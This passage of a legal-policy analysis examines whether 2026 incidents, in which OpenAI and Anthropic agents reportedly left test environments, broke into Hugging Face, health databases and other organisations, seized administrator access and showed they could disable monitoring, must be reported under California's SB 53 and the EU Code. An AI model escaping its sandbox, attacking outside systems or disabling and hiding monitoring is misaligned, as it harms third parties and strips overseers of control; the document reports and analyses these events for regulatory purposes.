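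The attack looks reportable under the Code, which OpenAI has signed. The company itself called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", so it is hard to describe as anything but serious. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July, so the five-day reporting deadline fell no later than 26 July. OpenAI could have argued that the Act excludes testing before release. That would help with the unreleased model but not with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already released, as long as it was also on the EU market. OpenAI could also have argued that the incident caused none of the four results listed in the Act.

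Any report to the AI Office would be confidential, so the public may never learn whether OpenAI filed one. The public first learned of the attack from Hugging Face, the week before OpenAI's announcement. That announcement and later technical and independent reports gave more detail.

### OpenAI's safeguards for internal use

The attack revived the dispute about OpenAI's safeguards for internal use. In February, OpenAI had said that its Preparedness Framework required these safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The founder of the Midas Project said the model behind the attack clearly had it and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*).

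Several experts told Nolan that the models also seemed to have reached Critical, the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI didn't directly say whether the models had reached that level, but said it was conducting a review. The framework's wording leaves OpenAI some room to argue that they had not, because one route to Critical requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough.

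Since May, OpenAI's designated framework under SB 53 had been a document other than its Preparedness Framework, so breaking a commitment in the Preparedness Framework didn't automatically violate the law. D could likewise keep its detailed rules for internal agents in a voluntary document.

### Government health databases

The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained unauthorised access to, or attacked, code databases, public information websites and "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information". The complaint's introduction doesn't name the governments.

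SB 53 treats such an intrusion much like the one at Hugging Face. Reading a million medical records causes no physical injury, and the law doesn't count a loss of privacy as bodily injury. If the agents changed a record and a patient received the wrong drug as a result, the third category would apply.

Under the EU rules, it could matter which country's database was accessed. If it belonged to an EU member state, access to patients' records would probably involve a breach of data protection duties, and OpenAI would have 15 days to report it even if the break-in weren't a serious cybersecurity breach. If it was Australia's Medicare portal, for instance, EU data protection law normally wouldn't cover the records. Any duty to report would then depend on the Code's five-day category for cyberattacks, whose wording has no territorial limit. OpenAI could object that the Act deals with risks to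 the EU market, but that objection is weak for a model sold in the EU, since agents that got into one country's health database could try the same thing in another.

### The three organisations breached by Anthropic's models

Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had also left their test environments and broken into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

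On these facts, Anthropic probably had nothing to report under SB 53. Engadget mentions no injury, and, as with OpenAI's agents, leaving a test environment doesn't necessarily involve deceiving the developer. The Code requires a report if the breaches were serious, and access to three real organisations seems serious enough. The five-day deadline runs from when Anthropic realised its models were involved, so it could have met the deadline if it realised this shortly before its announcement. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has signed the Code, and any report it made to the AI Office would be confidential.

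The disclosed incident that best fits SB 53 may be one that harmed nobody outside the company. Agents that OpenAI used internally showed that they could disable monitoring. If they actually disabled it and hid this, a model would have deceived its developer outside an evaluation. OpenAI would then have had 15 days from discovery to report the incident, provided that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Attorney General also alleges that swarms of experimental agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. That could qualify on the same conditions, although OpenAI might reply that the agents were being tested and broke into the systems without deceiving it.

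### What California learned without SB 53

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to follow its own policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, and SB 53 prohibits similar conduct, such as failing to follow a Framework or misleading the public about catastrophic risk. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them.

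According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though a loss of control in a test may never affect anyone outside the company. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta also alleges OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents" and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News, for *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI would keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

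If SB 53 had required a report on each loss of control, the state could have obtained descriptions of all 80 without a subpoena, but it would also have received many reports of trivial events. The Legislature found that timely reporting should help the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge, which is a reason to want reports before anyone is injured.

The vetoed SB 1047 would probably have required developers to report an attack by agents on a company that nobody had asked them to attack. Developers would have had 72 hours to report if, for example, a model autonomously did something its user hadn't requested and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Pho reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Governor Newsom made a mistake in choosing the narrower SB 53.

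OpenAI also wants a stricter law. According to Engadget, it proposed amending SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would cover the attack on Hugging Face and remove D's argument that testing isn't internal use. However, the quoted text requires monitoring and doesn't mention a deadline for reporting to the state. OpenAI also asked for stronger protections to stop models from getting around a developer's internal security controls, but the quoted text doesn't include a duty to tell California if, say, D's internal agent took over D's own servers.

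*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on implementing SB 53, concludes that California still has to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Without a new statute, the Office of Emergency Services could publish examples of what it considers deception under the fourth category, or explain whether it expects quarterly summaries to cover agents still being tested. Removing the injury requirement from the other categories would take new legislation.
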